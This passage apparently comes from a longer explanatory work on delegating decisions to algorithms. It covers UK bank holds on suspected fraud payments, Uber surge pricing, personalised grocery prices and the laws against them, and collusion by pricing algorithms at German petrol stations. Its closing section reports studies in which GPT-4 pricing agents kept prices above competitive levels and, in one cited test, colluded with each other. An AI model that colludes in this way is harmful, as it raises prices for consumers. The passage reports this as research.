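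A name check works well against a criminal who sends a false invoice with a new account number, but it does little against a fake investment, because the criminal can tell the victim which name to enter. British banks run a similar check, called Confirmation of Payee, on about 99% of transfers over Faster Payments, the country's near-instant payment system. Their customers still lose hundreds of millions of pounds a year to APP fraud.

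The ten seconds start only when the bank receives the payment order, so a bank can also intervene before then. One British bank added a notice to its app that shows whether the bank is really phoning the customer. According to the bank's own figures, the notice and new detection rules together reduced reported scams in which callers posed as the bank by more than 70%.

Once a payment order arrives, the software has to approve or refuse it using the information it already has. A mistaken approval is hard to reverse. Frontier Economics found that British receiving banks returned only 16% of the value of authorised push payment (APP) fraud claims.

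### What a hold adds

*The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* took effect in the UK on 30 October 2024. Faster Payments usually arrive almost at once, but the law already gave banks until the end of the next business day to complete them. The regulations allow up to three more business days if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day after the order. If a customer places an order on a Friday and no bank holiday intervenes, the bank has until the end of Monday to establish its grounds and until the end of Thursday to decide whether to make the payment.

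The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British banks, says in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that reasonable grounds need an objective factual basis and that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. Under the guidance, the bank may use the time only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the receiving bank. It must release the payment as soon as it is satisfied.

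A phone call to the customer can reveal facts missing from the bank's data, such as a stranger's instruction to lie about the purpose of the payment. The receiving bank may know that the destination account is a week old and has received money from six other people. Police may already be investigating the account.

The bank must also tell the customer why it has delayed the payment, in enough detail for her to understand the risk. A high score from a black-box model would not be enough. The bank has to find a reason that is true of the payment, such as the age of the receiving account, but it need not describe how the model reached its score. This standard is easier to meet than Rudin's standard for explanations of a model, and probably more useful to a customer deciding whether she is being cheated.

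If the customer still insists on paying after the call, the bank has to make the payment or refuse it under the usual rules, and a refusal may only send her to another bank. Payment firms therefore asked the FCA to confirm that they could use the hold to talk a customer out of paying, and the final guidance allows them to discourage her from paying by another route.

Both deadlines are partly policy choices. In share trading, competition forces firms to act quickly, but legislators chose the ten-second limit for euro transfers, mainly so that shops and small businesses would not have to wait for their money. A shopkeeper about to hand over a television needs the payment at once, while someone moving savings into a new investment would usually lose almost nothing by waiting until tomorrow. The EU limit applies to both if they use an instant transfer, whereas British law allows more time for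 whichever payment looks suspicious. So when a European bank says that a person would be too slow to review an instant transfer, part of the cost of delay, *D*, comes from the law.

### Who pays when the software is wrong

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of APP fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending bank pays the victim, normally within five business days, and the receiving bank covers half the cost. On a loss of £100,000, each bank must pay £42,500, and the victim loses £15,000 unless a bank chooses to pay more.

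The sending bank may deduct up to £100. It may also reject a claim if the customer did not take enough care, for example by ignoring relevant warnings or failing to report the scam promptly. Neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability made it materially harder for them to protect themselves. The rule does not cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a person's own accounts, or disputes with genuine sellers about the quality of goods.

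In Britain, a scam victim does not have to prove that the bank's model was faulty or find out why it let the payment through. The bank owes the same refund whether it uses a readable scorecard or a neural network, and it may have to pay even if it carried out every check. Refunds under the Instant Payments Regulation depend more on procedure, since a bank must refund a transfer if it went astray because the bank failed to carry out the name check properly.

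The refund rule also changes which payments are worth a phone call. In the earlier example, a call costing £20 was worthwhile for payments above £400 if the bank counted the whole loss. The table shows the threshold for a sending bank that counts only the share of the loss it would bear. The first two shares are average refund rates in 2023, when many large banks followed a voluntary refund code.

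| Sending bank | Share of the loss it bears | Smallest payment worth a £20 call |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the voluntary code, 2023 | 17% | £2,353 |
| Member of the voluntary code, 2023 | 68% | £588 |
| Any bank, on a fully refunded claim since October 2024 | 50% | £800 |

Banks that used to refund little now have a much stronger reason to intervene. Former members of the code have slightly less reason to check the payments they send, because the receiving bank now pays half. But they have a new reason to check the accounts that receive money, because their share of those losses rose from roughly nothing to half.

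The banks' behaviour broadly fits this. Frontier Economics found that six of 12 firms outside the code had introduced or changed payment delays since 2023, compared with two of 11 inside it. One firm outside the code expected the rule to cost it £15 million to £20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review of its controls, and the firm introduced new models and a system for holding suspicious payments. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

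The same liability gives banks a reason to hold too many payments. A bank that lets through a £10,000 scam will probably lose £5,000, but a bank that holds a genuine payment of that size owes the customer only the interest and charges that result directly from the delay, and not compensation for, say, an investment she missed. The FCA forbids unreasonable barriers to payments, and annoyed customers can leave, but neither sets an amount the bank must pay for each mistaken hold.

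### Whether fraud has fallen

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* that losses to APP fraud rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million (Seers, Reuters, June 2026). Frontier Economics, by contrast, found that in the year after the refund rule began, the monthly value of APP fraud over Faster Payments was about 21% lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year.

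Much of the difference arises because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. People who buy a fake investment may not notice for months or years, so claims closed in 2025 include many payments made before the rule. UK Finance also counts international payments and payments by larger businesses. It replied that data based on payment dates alone give an incomplete picture. The objection is fair because the £73 million leaves out scams that take more than six months to come to light.

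It is also hard to say how much of the fall the rule caused. It applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and the power to hold payments began only three weeks later. The best evidence that the rule helped is that the worst performers improved most. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut the value of that fraud by 52% to 94%, while some of the five that had received the least saw no reduction. This pattern is consistent with the new liability having worked, but unusually high fraud rates tend to fall anyway, and firms with poor controls had the most room to improve.

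Some of the fraud moved elsewhere. Losses from international APP scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Frontier Economics put the extra cost to banks and other payment firms at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If it adds an estimated £18 million for scams not yet reported and attributes the whole international increase to the rule, the result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the rule was probably worth its cost, because fraud would otherwise have grown. That conclusion covers one year and depends on how much fraud would have grown without the rule, which nobody can observe.

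The share of all APP losses that banks refunded to victims rose from 54% to 65%. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) gives a higher figure of 88%, or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026, because it excludes claims that banks judged ineligible. Firms rejected only 3% of claims on the ground that the victim had not been cautious enough, though one firm rejected more than a quarter for that reason. Refunds ranged from 21% to 94% of losses across firms, partly because firms record their cases differently.

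A refund does not undo all the harm. In a survey for the regulator, 85% of victims reported lasting effects such as anxiety or a loss of trust in other people. A bank that counts only the cost of refunds leaves out this harm, and would stop fewer scams than its customers might want.

### The missing count of mistaken holds

Eight firms told Frontier Economics that they had introduced holds or pauses for high-risk payments, but they supplied no comparable figures on how many payments they hold or how many of those are genuine. The FCA had asked banks to record the reason for each hold, how long it lasted and whether the payment eventually went through, so some of this information should exist. No one has published it, so outsiders know as little about mistaken holds as they do about false declines on cards.

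The interviews give some idea of the harm. One firm admitted it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another worried about businesses that could not pay their staff. A consumer group described a woman whose account was frozen even though she could hardly leave home and relied on online banking. But the financial ombudsman reported few complaints about delays, and the number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the first year of the refund rule.

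Firms can stop more fraud by intervening more often, even if their interventions don't become more precise. One firm raised its weekly alerts by 207% and reported a 193% rise in the value of fraud it prevented, so each alert stopped slightly less fraud on average. A large bank that spent £3.6 million on fraud staff still detects only 53% of the value of attempted scams before the payment goes through. This is a 43% improvement since 2021, which implies that the figure was then about 37%.

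### Narrower refunds and longer pauses

In June 2026, the UK was still the only country that required banks to refund victims of APP fraud, according to Seers. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU member states provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that would make banks refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. It would apply only after formal adoption and a transition period. Victims of fake romances or investments would generally have a weaker claim than in Britain. Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would be liable to banks for some refunds. British banks want a similar rule, since they pay for scams that often begin on social media.

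In Singapore, the police decide whether to delay payments. Under the Protection from Scams Act 2025, they can order banks to restrict a person's account if officers reasonably believe that person is about to pay a criminal. An order lasts up to 30 days at first, and the police can extend it. Four business days may be too short to change the mind of someone who has trusted a false partner for a year. A month gives relatives and the police longer to persuade them, but the account holder has to apply for access to their own money to pay for food and bills.

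## Surge fares and personalised grocery prices

The ride-hailing company Uber lets software change its fares without anyone approving them first, because a fare that suits the crowd outside a stadium at 10.45 p.m. may be wrong ten minutes later, when most of the crowd has gone. A bank, by contrast, can hold a suspicious transfer for days, usually with little loss to the payer. Under *surge pricing*, Uber's form of dynamic pricing, an algorithm multiplies the standard fare by a number such as 1.5 when too few drivers are free in an area. The rider must accept the higher fare before the app sends the request to drivers.

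### How a higher fare balances riders and drivers

Suppose 80 people near a stadium want a ride at the normal fare of $20, but only 40 cars are free. Half of the people get a car, mostly by luck. If the fare rises to $30, perhaps 30 people will take the train or wait, and ten more drivers will come to the area. There are then 50 cars for 50 riders. Ten more people get a ride than at $20, and every rider pays $10 extra.

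*The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* (Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, 2015) describes a night when surge pricing seemed to work. After a sold-out concert at New York's Madison Square Garden on 21 March 2015, the number of people opening the app nearby rose to as much as four times the usual level. The fare multiplier varied between 1 and 1.8 for 75 minutes, and the number of drivers in the area up to doubled. Requests rose less than app openings because some people saw the fare and decided to wait or travel another way. The *completion rate*, the share of requests that end in a finished trip, did not change, and the average wait was 2.6 minutes.

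A technical fault switched off Uber's surge pricing across New York City from 1.24 to 1.50 a.m. on 1 January 2015, and fares dropped from 2.7 times the standard rate to the standard rate. Expected waits rose to eight minutes, according to the abstract that Hall and colleagues published on Uber's website. How many people went without a ride is unclear. The abstract says 25% of requests went unfulfilled, but the paper says most riders did not get a car, and Business Insider read its chart as showing a completion rate below 20%. The figures may cover different periods, since the chart uses 15-minute intervals.

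Uber had an interest in these results. Hall was its head of economic research and Kendrick one of its data scientists. Nosko taught at the University of Chicago and took no payment from Uber, but relied on its data and help from its staff. All three acknowledge that drivers may have gone to the concert because they knew when it would end, rather than because fares rose. New Year's Eve is better evidence, since demand was high both before and during the outage. But the outage also stopped Uber from recording how many drivers were working, so the paper cannot show how many went home when fares fell.

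*Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, another study published on Uber's website, tests whether surge pricing affects where drivers go. A fault had hidden the map of surge areas from some drivers in ten cities, and the study compared the change in their behaviour with the change among drivers who could still see the map. Seeing the map explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to go. This supports Uber's account of how surge pricing works, though the range is wide.

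### What waiting for approval would cost

The outage gives a rough idea of the harm delay can do. After the concert, the highest multiplier lasted only five minutes. A manager who took five minutes to approve it would have raised the fare just as the crowd began to thin, and approving the next reduction late would have kept fares high for people who no longer had to compete for cars. Staffing is a smaller obstacle. If a city had 200 zones and the software recalculated each zone's fare every five minutes, people would have 2,400 changes an hour to approve. At 30 seconds each, that would take 20 people, which a large company could afford.

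The harm from delay would fall on riders who could not get a car and on drivers. Hall and colleagues calculate that drivers near the concert earned $3,520 during the surge period and would have earned 13% less for the same trips at standard fares. A single mistaken fare usually does little harm, because the rider sees it and can refuse it. In the delegation rule, *L* is therefore small and *D* is large, so ordinary surge fares are a good candidate for full delegation.

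### Who gains from a surge

Hall and colleagues judge the results by *total surplus*, the combined gains of riders and drivers. A rider's gain is the most they would have paid minus the fare. This measure counts a dollar the same whoever has it. If a banker would pay $60 to avoid a ten-minute walk and a nurse can afford only $25 to get home after a night shift, total surplus is higher when the banker gets the car.

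Later work suggests that riders as a group can still benefit from surge pricing. Olin Business School's *Research finds Uber's surge pricing benefits customers and drivers* (2017) describes a mathematical model in which riders gain if taxis cannot meet demand at busy times. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) uses Uber's data from Houston to compare surge pricing with a uniform fare, and estimates that riders gained while drivers and Uber lost slightly.

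These findings date from when riders could see the multiplier and drivers shared in the increase. Uber has since moved towards fares and pay that vary from trip to trip with no fixed link between them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers before and after such a change. Drivers' pay fell and became less predictable, Uber's share of the fare rose, and drivers spent longer waiting for work. The drivers volunteered their records, so they may not be typical, and a comparison of two periods cannot rule out other causes. Still, the 2015 finding by Hall and colleagues that a higher fare mostly goes to the driver may no longer hold. The old multiplier also showed riders how much demand had raised the fare, which they cannot tell from a final price alone.

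### The Sydney siege

On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. Many people nearby tried to leave at once, and Uber's algorithm raised fares to about four times the normal rate, according to news reports. Uber's Sydney office at first defended the increase as a way to bring more drivers into the area. After a public outcry, Uber made rides out of the city centre free and offered refunds to those who had paid.

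The algorithm did what Uber designed it to do. A crowd leaving a siege and a crowd leaving a concert both appear in the data as many riders and few free cars. The objective function was incomplete because it left out why people wanted to leave and whether they could reasonably wait for the fare to fall.

Returning to standard fares would not have solved the whole problem. New Year's Eve showed what can happen when fares are low and cars are scarce, and drivers had good reason to stay away from a gunman. Uber eventually made rides free and paid drivers a higher rate itself, an arrangement that an algorithm balancing riders and drivers through a single price would not produce.

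Uber had already agreed with New York's attorney general in July 2014 to limit surge fares during emergencies to the normal range of fares over the previous 60 days. Uber extended the policy to the rest of the United States, but it did not apply in Sydney.

An emergency cap depends on someone recognising the emergency, but that person makes one decision for a whole district, so the delay affects only the first few minutes, and the company can refund those riders. Uber could also let the software set fares alone up to a fixed multiplier and require a person's approval above it. With a limit of 2, the concert fares would have needed no approval, and a manager could have approved the New Year's Eve rate of 2.7 in advance. In Sydney, fares would have stopped at twice the normal rate while someone found out what was happening.

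### Different prices for the same groceries

A surge fare applies to everyone in the area who wants the same trip at the same time, whereas with personalised pricing two people see different prices for the same product at the same moment. In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), the retail analyst Neil Saunders suggests that shoppers tolerate changing prices for rides and flights but not for groceries because cars and aircraft seats are limited, while a supermarket usually has plenty of milk. He does not think personalised pricing is common among mainstream retailers, though shoppers would struggle to notice it because they see only their own screens.

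In 2025, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports had volunteers compare the prices they saw on the grocery delivery platform Instacart. Morgan (2026), in *How States Are Taking on Algorithmic Pricing*, reports that there were 193 volunteers. Some saw prices up to 23% higher than others did for the same product, in the same store and at the same time, according to NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*.

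Morgan writes that the prices depended on shoppers' habits and browsing history. Instacart denied this, saying that retailers were running tests in which its software assigned prices at random, without using personal data. New York's City Council also called the practice "algorithmic pricing experiments", in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. The study compared shoppers' screens, which established that prices varied but not why, so Morgan's claim about browsing history goes beyond the available evidence. To detect personalisation, researchers would have to find that certain kinds of shopper saw the higher prices more often. If 40% of regular customers and 40% of new ones saw the highest price, random assignment would be the simpler explanation. If the figures were 60% and 20%, Instacart's account would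 be hard to believe.

Random tests can still cost shoppers money. Retailers use them to learn how many sales they lose when they raise a price. If the item in the example costs the retailer $3.00, the profit on each sale is $1.00 at the lower price and $1.92 at the higher one. The higher price is more profitable as long as at least 53% of buyers stay. If a test shows that enough buyers stay, the retailer can raise the price for everyone.

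The NYC Food Policy Center writes that the pattern could add about $1,200 a year to a family of four's grocery bill, a rise of just under 8% for a family that spends $300 a week. To pay that much more, the family would have to see the higher prices nearly every time, which is unlikely if the software assigned them at random. Morgan describes bills as rising by up to 23%, but that was the largest gap for a single product.

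In December 2025, Instacart announced that it would no longer let retailers run these price tests on its platform. Shoppers could not tell that they were in a test, so Instacart had little reason to end the practice until someone compared the prices they were shown.

Other well-known examples are also weaker than they sound. The Council cited a television whose price in Target's app rose from $499.99 to $599.99 when a customer drove into the store's car park. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) reports the same case with the lower price inside the store. In both versions the price depended on the phone's location, and neither shows that the app estimated what this particular customer would pay. The Council also said that a ride-hailing company raises fares when a phone's battery is low, citing a former economist at the company. The economist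 appears to be Keith Chen of Uber, who said in 2016 that people with low batteries were more willing to accept surge fares, but that Uber did not use this to set prices.

Better evidence may come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, because it can demand companies' internal records. Morgan wrote in March 2026 that the FTC's leaders no longer prioritised its earlier study of surveillance pricing. According to Marketplace, the agency has since begun investigating several large airlines, ride-hailing companies and retailers, including Walmart.

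### A notice, a ban or a reason

American lawmakers have restricted surveillance pricing without waiting for better evidence. When Morgan wrote, New York's disclosure act was the only state law on surveillance pricing. By November 2026, *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, by EPIC, a privacy group that supports such laws, listed bans in Seattle, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey. Some of these laws cover only groceries. Hoodline (2026) reports that Maryland's governor signed the Protection From Predatory Pricing Act on 28 April 2026, and that its supporters presented it as the first state law to restrict data-driven grocery pricing.

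| Measure | Practice it covers | What it demands | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State, Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Prices an algorithm sets using the customer's personal data | A notice beside the price | In force; retailers have appealed |
| Maryland, Protection From Predatory Pricing Act | Data-driven grocery prices | A prohibition | Signed in April 2026 |
| New York State, One Fair Price Act | Surveillance pricing online and in shops, with exceptions | A prohibition | On the governor's desk in late November 2026 |
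| New York City, Introduction 891-A | Different prices for the same item, set by an algorithm using personal data | A prohibition, and an account of the price on request | On the mayor's desk in early December 2026 |

New York's disclosure act requires the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Requirements*, the same legislation restricts the use of data on characteristics such as ethnicity, age or disability to charge some groups more than others. The act exempts insurers, some financial institutions, certain subscription discounts, and location data that a taxi or ride-hailing service uses to calculate a fare from distance and travel time.

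The notice does not specify which data the seller used or whether those data raised or lowered the price, so a rider who sees the same sentence on every fare learns very little about any one of them. Uber shows the notice to New Yorkers while maintaining that it uses only location and demand, according to Liberal.gr's *Νέος νόμος στη Νέα Υόρκη για την γνωστοποίηση της εξατομικευμένης τιμολόγησης*, which summarises American press reports. Uber also calls the law poorly drafted.

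The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued before the law took effect. It argued in its complaint (National Retail Federation, 2025) that the state had no evidence that algorithmic pricing harms consumers, that existing law already prohibits discrimination and price gouging, and that the notice forces shops to express a misleading opinion. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case on 8 October 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025) reproduces much of his reasoning. American courts apply a fairly lenient test when a law makes a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. Rakoff found the notice factual because a shop has to display it only when it is true. He compared it to the calorie counts required on restaurant menus, and noted that retailers remain free to explain why they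 think algorithmic pricing is good for customers.

The federation gave notice of appeal that month, according to MLex's *US retail group appeals New York algorithmic-pricing law ruling* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports the challenge, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025).

### New York City's ban

The City Council passed its ban by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November 2026. *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), on the legislation tracker intro.nyc, still showed the bill awaiting the mayor's signature in early December. The mayor has said he supports the bill, which, according to Common Dreams, becomes law without his signature after 30 days unless he vetoes it. The ban takes effect a year later.

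*New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026), by Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a law firm that advises businesses, describes what the bill allows. Shops may still offer loyalty schemes that customers knowingly join, discounts for groups such as teachers or veterans, and discounts based only on a customer's past purchases from them. They may not combine purchase history with other personal data. A shop could send a voucher to everyone who bought coffee last month, but not only to coffee buyers whose browsing suggests they are about to switch to a rival, even though the voucher lowers the price. The bill also exempts location data that a company uses for limited purposes such as measuring supply and demand, so ordinary surge fares appear to remain legal.

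A business must tell customers who ask what personal data it considered in setting a price and how it used the data. This duty covers lawful personalised discounts as well as banned prices. A shop with a simple scorecard could answer that regular buyers get 5% off, but one with a black-box model would need a post-hoc explanation and might struggle to show that the explanation matches what the model did.

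The city can fine a business up to $1,000 for each violation and count each affected customer or transaction separately. A retailer that broke the rule in 10,000 sales could face fines of up to $10 million. It may also have to compensate customers, though the bill does not specify how to compensate someone whose personalised price was lower than everyone else's.

If Instacart's account is correct, neither the disclosure act nor the city's ban would clearly cover the tests that helped to prompt this legislation. Both apply only when personal data is used, and a price assigned at random need not use any. The city could argue that the software must recognise a customer's account to keep showing the same test price, and that an account number is personal data. The wording is broad enough to make this plausible, but no court has ruled on it.

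### Retailers' objections

Business groups say bans will raise prices. The Partnership for New York City's *Partnership testimony on surveillance pricing* argues that the city's bill would eliminate personalised discounts, and that fear of legal action would make firms drop even the offers the bill would still allow. Rossel, in *Zohran Mamdani*, quotes the head of a food retailers' association making a similar complaint about affordability.

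Whether a ban on personalised prices helps shoppers depends on what a shop would charge if it had to choose one price. Suppose an item costs a shop $4, one customer would pay $10 for it, and another would pay $6. With a single price, the shop earns most by charging $10 and losing the second customer. Personalised prices of $10 and $6 let the second customer buy, and nobody pays more, so a ban would harm shoppers. Now suppose the first customer would pay only $7. The best single price is then $6, and both customers buy. Personalised pricing would charge the first customer an extra dollar and help neither, so a ban would protect shoppers. Legislators have little data on which case is more common, and the retailers that have the data have not published it.

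The other main objection is that companies will face several sets of rules. The trade group NetChoice says that a business selling across the country would need a separate compliance system for one city. This objection is stronger while New York State's own ban awaits the governor. *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the legislature passed the state bill in June but still lets shops use electronic shelf labels, which can change prices for everyone.

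Bans may also be harder to defend in court than notices. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) describes a ruling of 29 September 2026 that temporarily blocked part of a New York law against software that coordinates rents. The judge treated the software's price recommendations as commercial speech, which the state may restrict only if the restriction fits its purpose reasonably well. She called the decision close. Her reasoning applies less well to software that changes a shop's prices by itself, because no person receives a recommendation. But the city's bill also bans advertising personalised offers, which restricts speech more directly.

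### Four questions before delegating a price

A company can decide which prices to delegate to algorithms before any law requires it to. In *Your AI is already setting prices*, an opinion article in Fortune, Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) advise against fully delegating a decision unless the company can reverse it quickly without setting a harmful precedent, it is routine enough to standardise, explicit internal rules govern it, and the company could repair an error without a public crisis. Candelon and Andres work for a private equity firm, and Manchon advises chief executives on pricing, so they have a professional interest in promoting pricing governance.

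A surge after a concert passes this test. The fare returns to normal within about an hour, concerts end every night, Uber can write down the rule and its limit, and it can refund an overcharge. A surge during a siege is not routine, and refunds did not prevent a public crisis, yet the software received similar numbers on both occasions. The test helps only if the company applies it in advance to a whole class of prices and decides how the software will detect exceptions, such as a multiplier above 2.

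The fourth question is the hardest to answer beforehand. A manager might reasonably have approved Instacart's price tests, since they were routine, followed rules and could end at any time, and a retailer could easily have refunded 92 cents. Whether an error causes a public crisis depends on how customers react when they find out, which companies judge poorly before customers have noticed anything.

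The test also does not account for the harm caused by delay. A card payment may fail the fourth question, since an apology does not undo an embarrassing refusal at a restaurant, but no person could decide in time whether to approve it. For slower decisions, such as next month's loyalty discounts, a single "no" is a better reason to involve a person, because waiting a day does almost no harm.

Candelon and colleagues open with a fashion platform whose software made 17,000 pricing decisions a day. Margins rose by 8% in 21 days, and three months later sales were down 40%. They do not name the company or give a comparison that would separate the effect of pricing from other causes, such as the season. If pricing was the cause, the example shows a gap in their test. Each decision might have passed all four questions because a shop can reverse any one price the next morning, but it is harder to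 win back customers who have concluded that its prices are unfair.

They suggest remedying this by letting measures such as complaints and repeat purchases override short-term margin. To find out whether frequent price changes drive customers away, the platform could keep prices steady for a random selection of product lines and compare repeat purchases over six months. Selecting by product rather than by customer would also avoid showing shoppers different prices for the same coat.

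## Competing pricing algorithms at German petrol stations

Drivers expect two petrol stations on the same road to compete, since either can win the other's customers by charging less. If both leave their prices to software, they may compete less without either owner intending it. Drivers gain little by going elsewhere if every station nearby has become more expensive, whereas shoppers who dislike one retailer's personalised prices can try another shop.

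Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied whether this happened in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. German stations have to disclose their prices, which gave the researchers detailed data and let each station's software follow its rivals almost continuously.

### Working out which stations used software

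The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software from how each station set its prices, because nobody had published a list of buyers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the study's four authors, lists four markers: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to competitors' changes, the response to crude oil price shocks, and the response to local weather shocks. For each marker, the researchers found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

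Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. For example, a station might buy the software because it faces a new competitor, and its margin would then fall because of the competitor rather than the software. The researchers therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects whether a station adopts the software but has no other effect on its margin. They chose the share of the brand's stations that had adopted the software, because a brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology for all its stations regardless of local conditions.

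### The effect on margins

Adopting a pricing algorithm raised a station's margin, the difference between its retail and wholesale price, by roughly 15%. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, to almost 40% above those in markets where none had. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the announcement of a talk by Ershov, gives this last figure as 30%. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) includes the often-quoted figures of 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for two-station markets where both adopt, which come from a 2020 draft. If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase would add €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

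The increase in margins took about a year to appear, according to the blog econlife (2020), which also relied on the draft. Neither the published abstract nor Clark and Ershov's summary includes this finding. Software that only found a better price for each station would probably have raised margins sooner, so the slow rise suggests that the algorithms were learning from each other's responses. It could also mean that owners took months to trust the software with larger changes.

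Clark and Ershov also report that where all the stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a competitor's increase. This is another sign of reduced competition, because a station has little reason to cut its price if it expects its rivals to match the cut immediately.

The stations identified as adopters may not have adopted pricing algorithms. A brand that gave its managers a new pricing policy in 2017 might produce the same breaks without any learning software. Part of the evidence is also circular, because the researchers used quick responses to competitors to identify adopters. Only the difference between price cuts and increases adds new evidence. The instrument could also fail if, for example, brands that paid for software also renovated their shops. But renovation should have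 raised margins at stations without competitors too, and those margins did not rise.

The data also cannot show whether neighbouring stations bought the same program. Harrington (2024) writes that many stations across Germany adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If two rivals use the same supplier, its program may in effect coordinate their prices, whereas two separate programs would have to learn to coordinate. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand.

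### How software learns to punish a price cut

Two separate programs can learn this in a simulation, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed. They used *Q-learning*, a method that keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price, given the prices both firms charged recently. After each period, the algorithm updates the estimate for the price it has just tried:

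new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here *a* sets how fast the algorithm learns, and δ sets how much future profit counts compared with current profit. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but during training it sometimes picks a price at random.

The simulated firms ended up charging more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other responded by temporarily charging low prices, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Nobody had programmed the low-price response, which economists call a punishment.

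An example shows why a firm would learn to avoid price cuts. It uses the same market as Calvano and colleagues, with amounts in the units of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), written here as dollars. Each unit sold costs $1 to supply. Under ordinary competition, both firms would charge $1.47 and earn $22.29 each per period. A single owner of both would charge $1.92 and earn $33.75 per period from each. In the example, both firms are charging $1.92 when firm A cuts its price to $1.66, its most profitable cut. The prices from period 2 onwards are invented, but they follow the pattern Calvano and colleagues describe.

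| Period | A's price | B's price | A's profit | Change from $33.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.75 | – |
| 1 | $1.66 | $1.92 | $40.99 | +$7.24 |
| 2 | $1.60 | $1.60 | $27.25 | −$6.50 |
| 3 | $1.70 | $1.70 | $30.42 | −$3.33 |
| 4 | $1.80 | $1.80 | $32.66 | −$1.09 |
| 5 | $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.75 | – |

The cut gains firm A $7.24 at first but then costs it $10.92. After enough such trials, A's algorithm will assign a low value to cutting its price when both prices are high. B's algorithm learns to respond with a low price because B would lose customers by staying at $1.92 while A's price is low. Both prices drift upwards again because each firm earns more as the other's price rises.

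Critics doubt that firms could use such algorithms in practice. Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, and a competitor could exploit it. Simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. Calvano and colleagues found similar results with more firms, unequal costs and uncertain demand, which partly answers the last objection. Slow training is a more serious obstacle for a shop that cannot afford to test thousands of prices.

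### Pricing agents built on language models

Fish and colleagues tested whether a language model, which needs no training on the particular market, would do the same. Two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 competed for 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits for up to the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written earlier. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor being a computer program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

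The researchers tried two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. In one, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the other, they pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. A shop owner could easily have written either version without expecting it to affect competition.

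The agents' notes suggest one reason. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences about their plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with advice to avoid a price war. Prices rose slightly, by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Advice to undercut the competitor lowered them by about the same amount.

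In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. The average price was $1.79 and the median $1.72, so after two years of improvement the models still charged more than the competitive price of $1.47. Other experiments give the models more ways to coordinate. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a 2024 study in which firms run by language models divided up a market without direct communication, each concentrating on different products. Fish and colleagues also mention a test by the company Andon Labs in which models could communicate by other means and did so to collude.

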